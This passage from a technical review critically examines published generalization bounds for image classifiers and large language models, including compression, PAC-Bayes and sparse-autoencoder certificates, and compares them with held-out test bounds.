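Apart from the training error, however, nothing in the formula depends on the network. Each bound is the training error plus a constant: 36.65 points for regions around random points in pixel space, 31.97 for regions in the feature space of a pretrained ResNet-18, and 26.49 for regions based on clusters of validation images. The bound therefore ranks networks by training error alone, as three examples with the last partition show:

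| Network | Training error | Test error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 V1 | 13.1% | 23.9% | 39.6% |
| ViT L 16 V1 | 3.5% | 20.3% | 30.0% |
| RegNet Y 128GF e2e | 5.6% | 11.8% | 32.1% |

(The RegNet bound is the training error plus 26.49. The published table gives 30.3 percent, but several of its RegNet and ViT values appear to be in the wrong rows.)

A constant gap can't be right for trained networks. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, an Inception network fitted 95.2 percent of random labels on the ImageNet training images. Randomizing the labels doesn't change the images, so the counts $m_i$ stay the same, and the theorem would limit that network's error on new randomly labeled images to 31.3 percent, but the true error rate is 99.9 percent.

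The proof mistakenly holds the trained model fixed and then treats the training examples as independent draws from the source. Training chose the model using those examples, so fixing the model changes their distribution. If a network has memorized its training set, for instance, knowing the network reveals the examples. The argument works for a model that doesn't depend on the sample, but for such a model Hoeffding's inequality would add only 0.11 points instead of 26. The published numbers are therefore not valid guarantees for the trained networks.

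According to Bazinet and colleagues, the original experiments built their partitions by clustering the training set itself, which seems to violate the theorem's condition. A later version of the paper states the condition and uses the three partitions above. The partitions based on random points in pixel space and on validation images satisfy it. The one based on ResNet-18 features does not if that network was pretrained on ImageNet, as PyTorch's version was. When Bazinet and colleagues recomputed the bound with a partition from separate data, they got 86.6 percent on MNIST and 90.6 percent on CIFAR-10, where random guessing has an error rate of 90 percent.

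Than and Phan also propose a finer bound that uses the true error rate in each region. Its correlation with test error across models is 0.99, but they estimated the regional error rates from validation images. Test error is a weighted average of those rates, so a high correlation is almost inevitable. The version they can compute from training data alone has a correlation of 0.79 with test error, the same as training error does.

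### Charging for active features

*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2026) leaves a language model's weights unchanged and measures the complexity of its internal activations. A sparse autoencoder, which is a second network, rewrites the activations at one layer as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The rest of the model then runs on this reconstruction.

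They count how many of the D features in the dictionary are ever active on a calibration text, and call this set of G features the pool. The sparse semantic dimension is G log(eD/G), an upper limit on the logarithm of the number of pools of that size. With probability at least 1 − δ over m independent sequences, the theorem limits the original model's risk to

$$\hat R(h) + \hat\varepsilon + \eta B + B\sqrt{\frac{G\log(eD/G) + \log(2/\delta)}{2m}} + B\sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

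Here h is the model with the autoencoder inserted and only the pool's features available, ε̂ is the average difference in loss that the autoencoder causes, η is the share of inputs that activate a feature outside the pool, and B is the largest possible loss. The theorem assumes that the language model and the autoencoder were fixed before anyone drew the evaluation data.

The experiments used GPT-2 small and Gemma-2B, an open-weight Google model with about 2 billion parameters. The evaluation data was 70,000 sequences of 32 tokens from C4, a collection of web text. The calibration text had either 200,000 tokens (6,250 sequences) or 32,000 (1,000 sequences). Losses and bounds are in bits per token.

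| Model and calibration text | Pool / dictionary | Loss of h | ε̂ | η | Bound | Uniform guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, 200k | 24,399 / 24,576 | 7.37 | 0.22 | 0.012 | 14.84 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2 small, 32k | 24,121 / 24,576 | 7.37 | 0.22 | 0.329 | 20.11 | 15.62 |
| Gemma-2B, 200k | 16,001 / 16,384 | 6.43 | 0.50 | 0.004 | 13.60 | 17.97 |
| Gemma-2B, 32k | 15,852 / 16,384 | 6.44 | 0.50 | 0.100 | 15.42 | 17.97 |

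Three of the four bounds are non-vacuous. GPT-2's bound with the shorter calibration text is vacuous because a third of the evaluation sequences activated a feature outside the pool, which adds 5.5 bits.

The certified model has the same weights as the original, but smoothing changes the probabilities it assigns to tokens. The smoothing strength is 0.5, which can raise the loss on a token by as much as 1 bit.

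The pools use 99 percent of the dictionary for GPT-2 and 98 percent for Gemma, so the formula greatly overstates the number of possible pools. Choosing 24,399 features out of 24,576 is the same as choosing 177 to leave out, and the logarithm of the number of ways to do that is about 1,050. The formula gives 24,575, which is more than even the logarithm of the number of all subsets of the dictionary (about 17,000). With the exact count, GPT-2's complexity term falls from 7.0 bits to 1.4, and the 200k bounds for both models fall to about 9.3 bits. Even GPT-2's vacuous bound would drop to 15.3 bits, just below the threshold.

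This term is unnecessary in these experiments because Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal chose the pool on separate calibration data, so h was already fixed when they evaluated it. A union bound over pools corrects for using the evaluation data to choose a pool, which they did not do. They acknowledge that applying Hoeffding's inequality to the original model would give a tighter bound, but argue that it would offer no insight into why the model generalizes.

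Their own measurements give little support for that explanation. When they replaced the English text with random tokens, GPT-2's complexity term only fell from 6.96 to 6.95 bits. The bound rose to 25.2 bits, but mostly because the model predicts random tokens badly. They also take Gemma's better bounds as a sign that larger models have more compressible representations, but Gemma's complexity term is smaller because its autoencoder has a smaller dictionary, whose size the autoencoder's developers chose.

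The term also doesn't account for memorization in the weights, because it counts only pools of features. This bound, like those for adapted models, is therefore invalid if the language model was trained on the evaluation text.

### The same data as a test set

Each of these studies had labeled data that could have served as a test set for the original model. The next table compares the published bounds with held-out bounds on that data, at the same confidence level. The comparison assumes that the original model's error on the images set aside equals its reported test error, and that the ImageNet network's developers didn't tune it on the validation images.

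| Model | Held-out data | Published bound | Held-out bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST network | 10,800 images | 1.79% | 0.7% |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | 9,000 images | 17.36% | 6.4% |
| RegNet Y 128GF e2e on ImageNet | 50,000 images | 32.1%, not valid for a trained network | 12.0% |
| GPT-2 small, smoothed | 70,000 sequences | 14.84 bits | At most about 7.7 bits |
| Gemma-2B, smoothed | 70,000 sequences | 13.60 bits | At most about 7.0 bits |

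The surrogate method is still useful when labels are expensive. An organization could train a safety classifier on every labeled example it has, train a surrogate on a random half of them, test the surrogate on the other half, and measure how often the two classifiers disagree on unlabeled conversations. Next-token prediction lacks this advantage because every text comes with its own labels, so anyone with new text for measuring the disagreement between two language models could use it to test the original directly.

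## How much of observed generalization the numbers explain

A held-out test usually gives a tighter guarantee than a bound computed from training data, so the main reason to compute such a bound is to explain why the model generalizes. Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) draw a similar distinction in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*. In their view, a validation score measures performance after the fact and gives little insight into why an algorithm works, while a good bound should predict performance under many conditions.

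### The argument from compressibility

The case for an explanation has three premises:

1. The bound is valid, so the model's loss on new data is almost certainly below the computed value.
2. That value beats a baseline, usually uniform guessing.
3. It does so because the model fits the training data and has a short description.

The conclusion is that language models generalize because they are compressible.

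Wilson makes the fullest case for this view. He attributes generalization to "soft inductive biases", meaning that a learner can represent almost anything but prefers the simpler of two solutions that fit equally well. His example is a degree-150 polynomial with a penalty that increases with the power of each term. If the data points lie on a straight line, the fitted polynomial is a line, because higher powers would add to the penalty without improving the fit. If the data is pure noise, the polynomial uses the higher powers to fit it exactly. The penalty can explain this difference, but the number of coefficients can't, because it is the same in both cases.

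Wilson also discusses a test that Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2021. A measure of generalization must take different values for real and random labels, because only real labels make generalization possible. VC dimension and Rademacher complexity fail this test, while Dziugaite and Roy's PAC-Bayes bounds pass it. Wilson adds a more gradual version, in which the share of wrong CIFAR-10 labels increases, for a standard image network and a Gaussian process, a model that puts a probability distribution directly on functions. As the share increases, the Gaussian process still fits every label, but its test accuracy declines steadily. The marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the training labels under the prior, declines for both models. A higher marginal likelihood corresponds to a tighter PAC-Bayes bound.

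An explanation must pass the test, but a held-out score would pass it too. The conclusion also goes further than the theorem, which proves only that a good fit and a short description are enough for generalization. It doesn't prove that a model with a long description would fail to generalize, or that an uncompressed model generalizes for the same reason as its compressed copy. Better evidence would show compressibility and generalization changing together when the data changes.

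### Shuffled text and random sequences

Lotfi and colleagues looked for such evidence in their document-level work by shuffling the tokens within each training sequence. A model trained on shuffled text can use the words in its context but not their order. All the bounds got worse. The bound on top-1 error became vacuous, but those on top-100 error and log loss did not, which suggests that a model can still guess tokens that suit the general context, even if it can rarely guess the exact next one.

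This result is weaker evidence than it seems. Shuffling destroys the information in word order, which raises the training loss for any predictor, even a perfect one. The bound can therefore get worse even if the compressed file gets no longer. A worse bound shows only that shuffled text is harder to predict, which a test score would also show. The random-label experiments are more convincing because the networks could fit both true and random labels, so training error alone could not explain the difference.

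The number-sequence experiment comes closer to separating the two effects. In it, quantization made GPT-2 small forget random integers faster than patterned ones. Lotfi and colleagues drew the random integers from those in the patterned sequences and trained each model for 1,000 passes. They compare the result to a finding by Jin and colleagues that smaller models can still learn from examples in a prompt but lose the ability to recall facts.

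The experiment measured accuracy on the training sequences, though, so it didn't measure generalization. The bound couldn't have distinguished the two models either. At 3 bits per weight, each file would have 372 million bits for about 30,000 integers, so the complexity term for an error rate would be about 66 for both.

### Guaranteed and measured performance

We can measure how much a bound explains by the share of a model's improvement over uniform guessing on new data that the bound guarantees.

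| Model | Uniform guessing | Bound | Actual value | Share guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small with SubLoRA, document-level | 15.62 bits | 12.12 bits | 10.53 bits | 69% |
| GPT-2 small, quantized, token-level | 15.62 bits | 7.61 bits | about 4.35 bits | 71% |
| LLaMA2-7B at 2 bits per weight, top-1 error | 99.99% | 47.6% | about 40.0% | 87% |
| LLaMA2-70B at 2 bits per weight, top-1 error | 99.99% | 56.2% | about 34.9% | 67% |
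| Typical compute-optimal model at 3 bits per weight | 10.8 nats | 3.8 nats | about 2 nats | 80% |

(The actual value in the second row is the held-out loss of a normally trained GPT-2 small. The LLaMA2 values are the earlier estimates of error on the sample. The last row uses typical figures from *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, where the 2 nats is a training loss.)

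These shares are high partly because uniform guessing is a weak baseline. A Markov chain that uses only the previous token has a bound of 10.5 bits, so its loss is probably no higher than that. With the Markov chain as the baseline, the quantized GPT-2's bound guarantees at most 47 percent of the improvement, and the SubLoRA model's bound guarantees none. All the rows except the first also rely on token-level theorems, which cover only the contexts in the training text.

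*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* divides the loss on new text into three parts: the loss that no predictor could avoid, the model's excess loss on its training text, and the generalization gap. The paper describes the gap as extremely small compared with the other two parts for language models that see their data only a few times. Yet its bound on the gap is about 1.8 nats, nearly as large as the whole training loss. The bound rules out a model that has only memorized its training text and guesses at random on new text, since that model's gap would be nearly 9 nats, but it allows a gap of 1.5 nats as well as one of 0.01.

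A small gap between training and test loss isn't surprising if training passes over the data only once, because the training curve then already measures performance on new text. It is harder to explain why that curve falls from 10.8 nats to about 2, and the bounds can't explain it because the training loss is one of their inputs. They do show that memorized text can't account for most of the final model's low loss, which is useful when training repeats the data or when only the finished model is available.

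### How the bounds change with model size

Larger language models predict new text better, so an explanation of generalization should account for this. The published bounds change differently with model size because the studies made different choices about the data and the code.

| Study | Data as the model grows | File as the model grows | Published bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| SubLoRA, 124 to 849 million parameters | Fixed | Need not grow | 12.12 to 12.01 bits |
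| Quantized GPT-2, 124 to 774 million | Fixed | Grows in proportion | 7.61 to 10.47 bits |
| LLaMA2 at 2 bits per weight, 7 to 70 billion | Fixed | Grows in proportion | 4.28 to 6.14 bits |
| Compute-optimal Pythia | Grows in proportion | Grows in proportion | Falls along with the training loss |

SubLoRA's bounds are nearly the same at every model size. For the five sizes Lotfi and colleagues tested, they are 12.12, 11.96, 11.95, 12.10 and 12.01 bits. On top-100 error, the smallest model has the best bound. Ordinary models improve much more with size. From the smallest GPT-2 to the 762-million-parameter one, perplexity on the WikiText-103 dataset falls from 37.5 to 22.05, which is an improvement of about 0.77 bits per word. SubLoRA's bound improves by only 0.02 bits between about the same two sizes.

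Lotfi and colleagues also say their results disprove the claim that larger models are simply better at regurgitating training data. But their bounds cover models whose learned part takes up only kilobytes, which can't store much text however large the full model is. A normally trained model with 849 million parameters can memorize far more text, and the SubLoRA bound doesn't apply to it.

When the training data is fixed, larger quantized models have worse bounds because the penalty in the bound grows with each extra bit in the model file, whether or not that bit stores memorized text. An encoding that used fewer bits per weight for larger models could weaken or reverse this trend. Along the compute-optimal frontier, the bound improves mainly because the training loss falls.

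Researchers noticed a similar puzzle in image classifiers with learned priors, where the KL divergence didn't grow with the size of the network. Picard-Weibel and colleagues suggest that this is because a larger network trained on the first part of the data already makes fewer errors, so moving the posterior away from that prior reduces the error less. This doesn't explain why the larger network performs better in the first place.

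Each of these trends depends on how many bits a particular code uses per data point, and a better code could change the result. None of them directly measures how generalization changes with size.

### Limits on uniform convergence

A uniform convergence bound limits the difference between training and population risk for all hypotheses in a set at once. Nagarajan and Kolter argued in 2019 that such bounds may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning, even if the set contains only the hypotheses that training would return.

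A simple example is a linear classifier whose inputs each have an informative part and thousands of coordinates of random noise. Gradient descent learns the informative part but also picks up a little of the noise in every training example. On new inputs, the effects of that noise nearly cancel out, so the error rate is low. If the sign of the noise is reversed in every training example, the resulting dataset is just as likely as the original, but the same classifier gets nearly all of it wrong, because the noise it picked up now counts against the correct labels. A uniform guarantee has to hold for typical datasets, including this one, so it must allow a gap of nearly 100 percentage points between the error rate on the dataset and the error rate on new inputs, even though the classifier generalizes well.

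Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020) report in *Generalization bounds for deep learning* that the result extends to bounds whose complexity term depends only on the trained hypothesis, including standard PAC-Bayes bounds for deterministic networks. The result also applies to the countable hypothesis bound. Hoeffding's inequality holds in both directions, so the classifier's complexity term would have to be large enough to cover its error on the reversed dataset too. This means no code fixed in advance can give this classifier a short description.

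Compressing the classifier by deleting its noise weights leaves one with a short description, a tight bound, and the same predictions on nearly all new inputs. Valle-Pérez and Louis credit Negrea and colleagues with this approach, which resembles the surrogate method. Published bounds for quantized language models cover only the quantized surrogate. These bounds are non-vacuous, so the quantized models aren't like the uncompressed classifier in the example, but the example shows why a compressed copy may have such a bound when the original has none.

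Valle-Pérez and Louis mention other ways around the result. It concerns particular families of data distributions, and the same kinds of bounds may be tight for others. A complexity term may also depend on the data in ways other than through the hypothesis. The argument also does not cover some one-sided bounds for models with no training errors, but language models always make training errors.

### No bound is tight everywhere

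A generalization bound is uniformly tight if it is close to the true risk for every learning algorithm and every data distribution. Gastpar and colleagues prove that no bound can be uniformly tight when the training set is small compared with what the hypothesis set can express.

Suppose a set of images has arbitrary yes-or-no labels, and half of the images are in the training set. An analyst receives the training set and a classifier that fits it perfectly. The classifier may come from an algorithm that always returns that same classifier when it fits the training set, and it may happen to label every image correctly, for an error rate of zero. Or it may come from an algorithm that fitted the training labels and guessed the rest, in which case it is wrong on about half of the unseen images, or a quarter of all images. The analyst has the same information in both cases, so any estimate of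 the error rate must be off by at least 1/8 in one of them. Gastpar and colleagues prove that such failures affect nearly half of the combinations of algorithm and distribution they consider.

A bound can fail to be tight even when it uses full knowledge of the training algorithm. Parity functions, which output whether the number of ones among certain input bits is odd, are an example. With fewer examples than input bits, several parity functions fit the sample. An algorithm that favors some of them will be perfect if the true function is a favored one, and otherwise right half the time. The training data can be the same in both cases, so no bound for such an algorithm can be tight for every distribution.

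Gastpar and colleagues argue that their first theorem covers many PAC-Bayes and compression bounds, though they acknowledge that others may disagree. The countable hypothesis bound fits their description because it depends only on the training set, the hypothesis and a fixed prior, so it can't be uniformly tight. In the image example, a classifier that fits arbitrary labels usually needs a long description, so its bound is high even if the classifier happens to be right.

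A compression bound can be useful without being tight for every distribution. It can be tight only for distributions on which a predictor with a short description does well. Gastpar and colleagues recommend that researchers state which distributions a bound is meant for, and choosing a code does something similar, because the code determines which predictors have short descriptions. They also mention the counterargument that uniform tightness may not matter, since it's easy to check whether a bound is tight for a particular trained model. Their first theorem may not apply to large language models, because it requires a VC dimension at least twice the sample size. The rough estimate of the VC dimension for an 8-billion-parameter model was 6 trillion, well below twice its 15 trillion training tokens.

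### Whether bounds rank models correctly

Even a loose bound could help explain generalization if it were lower for models that do better on new data. Jiang and colleagues tested more than 40 measures this way in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019). According to Valle-Pérez and Louis, Jiang's team trained image networks with many different settings and reported how well each measure predicted generalization on average. Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) replied that an average can hide serious failures. They found measures that tracked generalization when one setting changed but failed badly when another did, and proposed judging each measure by its worst case.

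Neither study tested the bounds used for language models. Jiang and colleagues mainly examined the size of the weights and how much noise the weights tolerate. We can apply the same standard to the published language-model results. In the document-level study, the bounds rank the three compressed versions of GPT-2 small in the same order as their held-out losses, which are 10.53 bits for SubLoRA, 11.21 for LoRA alone and 13.85 for the subspace alone. But the normally trained model has the best held-out loss and by far the worst bound.

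For LLaMA2-7B, raising the precision from 2 to 3 to 4 bits per weight lowers the estimated top-1 error on the sample from 40.0 to 38.1 to 37.4 percent. The bounds barely change, at 47.6, 47.2 and 47.6 percent.

An upper bound can be valid without ranking models correctly. But if a bound doesn't follow differences in performance, it can't explain them. Valle-Pérez and Louis propose seven tests for a theory of generalization that cover this and more. Compression bounds for language models do well on some of them:

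| Test | Result for compression bounds |
|---|---|
| Reflects the difficulty of the data | Yes for the total, though the training loss may account for it |
| Improves correctly with more data | Right direction, but the rate depends on the code |
| Reflects differences between architectures | Depends on the compression method |
| Reflects differences between training algorithms | Not tested in the studies above |
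| Is close to the true error | Non-vacuous, but far above the true gap |
| Is cheap to compute | Yes: 45 minutes on one GPU for a document-level bound, after training |
| Is rigorous | Yes, if the data and the prior meet the assumptions |

### How much the prior must contain

Picard-Weibel and colleagues criticize PAC-Bayes explanations more directly. They calculate how much weight a prior must give to good predictors for a bound to reach a target value. Under a theorem by Catoni, an error bound of 1.5 percent on 60,000 examples requires a prior weight of at least 5.3 × 10⁻¹² on predictors with less than 1.65 percent training error.

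That sounds like very little, but few priors would meet the condition by accident. For MNIST, they compare three priors:

| Prior | Weight on predictors with less than 1.65% error |
|---|---|
| Random guesses for each image | Below 10⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ |
| Images sorted perfectly into 20 groups, with a random digit for each group | 1.9 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Images sorted perfectly into ten digits, with the digits' names in random order | 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ |

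Only the last prior meets the condition, and it already contains nearly everything there is to learn. Picard-Weibel and colleagues conclude that a good bound requires a prior that favors good predictors on data with real patterns. They think this conflicts with treating the prior as only a device for the proof.

A similar calculation for language models shows that a code chosen without looking at the text can give a trained model far more prior weight than the probability of matching its accuracy by chance. At 3 bits per parameter, quantized GPT-2 small has a prior weight of about $e^{-258\text{ million}}$. Its token-level bound guarantees that its top guess is right about 25 percent of the time. A predictor that picked each of OpenWebText's 9 billion tokens at random would reach that accuracy with probability about $e^{-19\text{ billion}}$.

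Picard-Weibel and colleagues accept that bounds based on compression priors are informative without a learned prior, but they credit the idea of compression rather than PAC-Bayes theory. This seems fair, and Wilson's argument can still hold. The theorem proves that a short description limits overfitting. An explanation also requires that a short description exists, which is a fact about trained networks and text that the theorem does not establish.

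Their other objection is to learned priors, so it doesn't apply to a compression bound whose code is chosen without using the training data. They recalculated 14 published results and found that an ordinary test-set bound was tighter than the PAC-Bayes certificate in 13.

### Why training finds compressible models

A bound takes a model's measured compressed size as given. To explain generalization fully, we would also have to know why training finds compressible models when many others fit the data equally well.

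Perhaps such models are easier to find. Wilson argues that they tend to lie in flat regions, where the weights can change without raising the loss much, and that these regions take up more of the space of possible weights as networks grow. He cites experiments in which Chiang and colleagues used a "guess and check" method, drawing random weights until a network fit the training data. The resulting networks generalized about as well as those from ordinary training. Geiping and colleagues found that large image networks do nearly as well when trained without the usual randomness. The optimizer's biases may help networks generalize, but they don't seem necessary for it.

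Guess and check samples random networks until one fits all m training examples. If a share p of random networks fits them, the PAC-Bayes posterior is the prior restricted to those networks, and its KL divergence from the prior is exactly log 1/p. The expected number of guesses is 1/p, so the bound is tighter when a fitting network is easier to find by chance.

With 1,000 examples, p = 10⁻²⁰ and δ = 0.05, the divergence is 46 nats, and the small-kl bound on the average error rate is 5.2 percent. For random yes-or-no labels, p averages 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, because each network fits only one of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ labelings. At that value, the bound is about 50 percent, which is no better than chance.

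Valle-Pérez and Louis derived a closely related bound from the marginal likelihood and tested it in more than 1,000 experiments with 19 network architectures and five image datasets. The bound was non-vacuous and captured the effects of data difficulty, training set size and architecture, but not the effects of the optimizer or network width. This is good evidence that random networks already favor functions that suit image data.

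Random weights don't necessarily favor useful functions. Picard-Weibel and colleagues point out that very wide and deep networks with certain standard random weights produce outputs that hardly depend on the input. Such functions are simple but useless, and a prior concentrated on them gives a loose or vacuous bound.

The evidence for language models is less direct, because nobody can find a working one by guessing. If a model holds 100 million bits of learned information, that would take around $2^{100\text{ million}}$ tries. Goldblum and colleagues instead studied which sequences language models favor, and Lotfi and colleagues report that the models preferred number sequences of low complexity, even with random, untrained weights. Wilson adds that this preference is stronger in larger language models. But a preference for simple outputs isn't the same as a short description of the trained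 weights, so these results suggest a cause without measuring its effect on the bound.

*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* partly explains why larger models are easier to quantize. Rounding a weight does little harm if the loss is nearly flat in that direction. The steepness in each direction depends on the Hessian, the loss's matrix of second derivatives. If only a few directions are steep, the harm from rounding should shrink as models grow. In the paper's measurements, steepness declines quickly enough, but not every condition of the argument holds, and the quantization method it requires takes too much computation to run. The paper does not explain why the Hessian has this form. It also says that the training curve is evidence of low complexity but does not explain it.

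A preference for simplicity also helps only if the data is simple. The no-free-lunch theorems prove that every learner does equally well on average over all possible datasets, most of which are noise. Wilson, following Goldblum and colleagues, argues that real data also tends to have low complexity, so one kind of network can succeed on many problems. In one of Goldblum and colleagues' examples, networks designed for images had preferences that were also useful for tabular data. This match between networks and real data would explain why trained networks have short descriptions, but a generalization bound doesn't imply that networks prefer simplicity or that real data is simple.

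### New tasks and shifted data

People use language models for tasks that look little like a random sample of web pages. A bound for one source of text can cover another only if the two are similar enough. If no document is more than B times as likely under the new source as under the old one, then for any nonnegative loss, the new risk is at most B times the old risk. A 50 percent bound on the error rate therefore rises to 100 percent at B = 2, which guarantees nothing. For a specialized task, B may be in the thousands, or infinite if the task includes text that the old source never produces.

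A model can also fail at a rare task within the same source with little effect on its average loss. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to an arithmetic problem. With a smoothing strength of 0.1, the loss on a token can't exceed about 19 bits, so failing at every one of these answers adds at most 0.002 bits to the average loss. No published bound is precise enough to detect a difference that small.

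Compression bounds can cover a new task if someone collects labeled examples of it. Wilson describes work by Goldblum and colleagues that uses a network trained on one problem to derive non-vacuous bounds for other problems, and even for other types of data. As with the bounds for fine-tuning, the original network can be part of the decoder. Such a bound shows that what the network learned is useful on the new task, but only after the examples have been collected. The original bound can't be used to predict which tasks a model will handle well.

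*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* suggests that the quality of the text a model generates may matter more than its loss on natural text, but the token-level theorem covers only contexts that occur in the training data. When a model generates text, it chooses each token and then continues from the result, so its context soon becomes a passage that isn't in that data.
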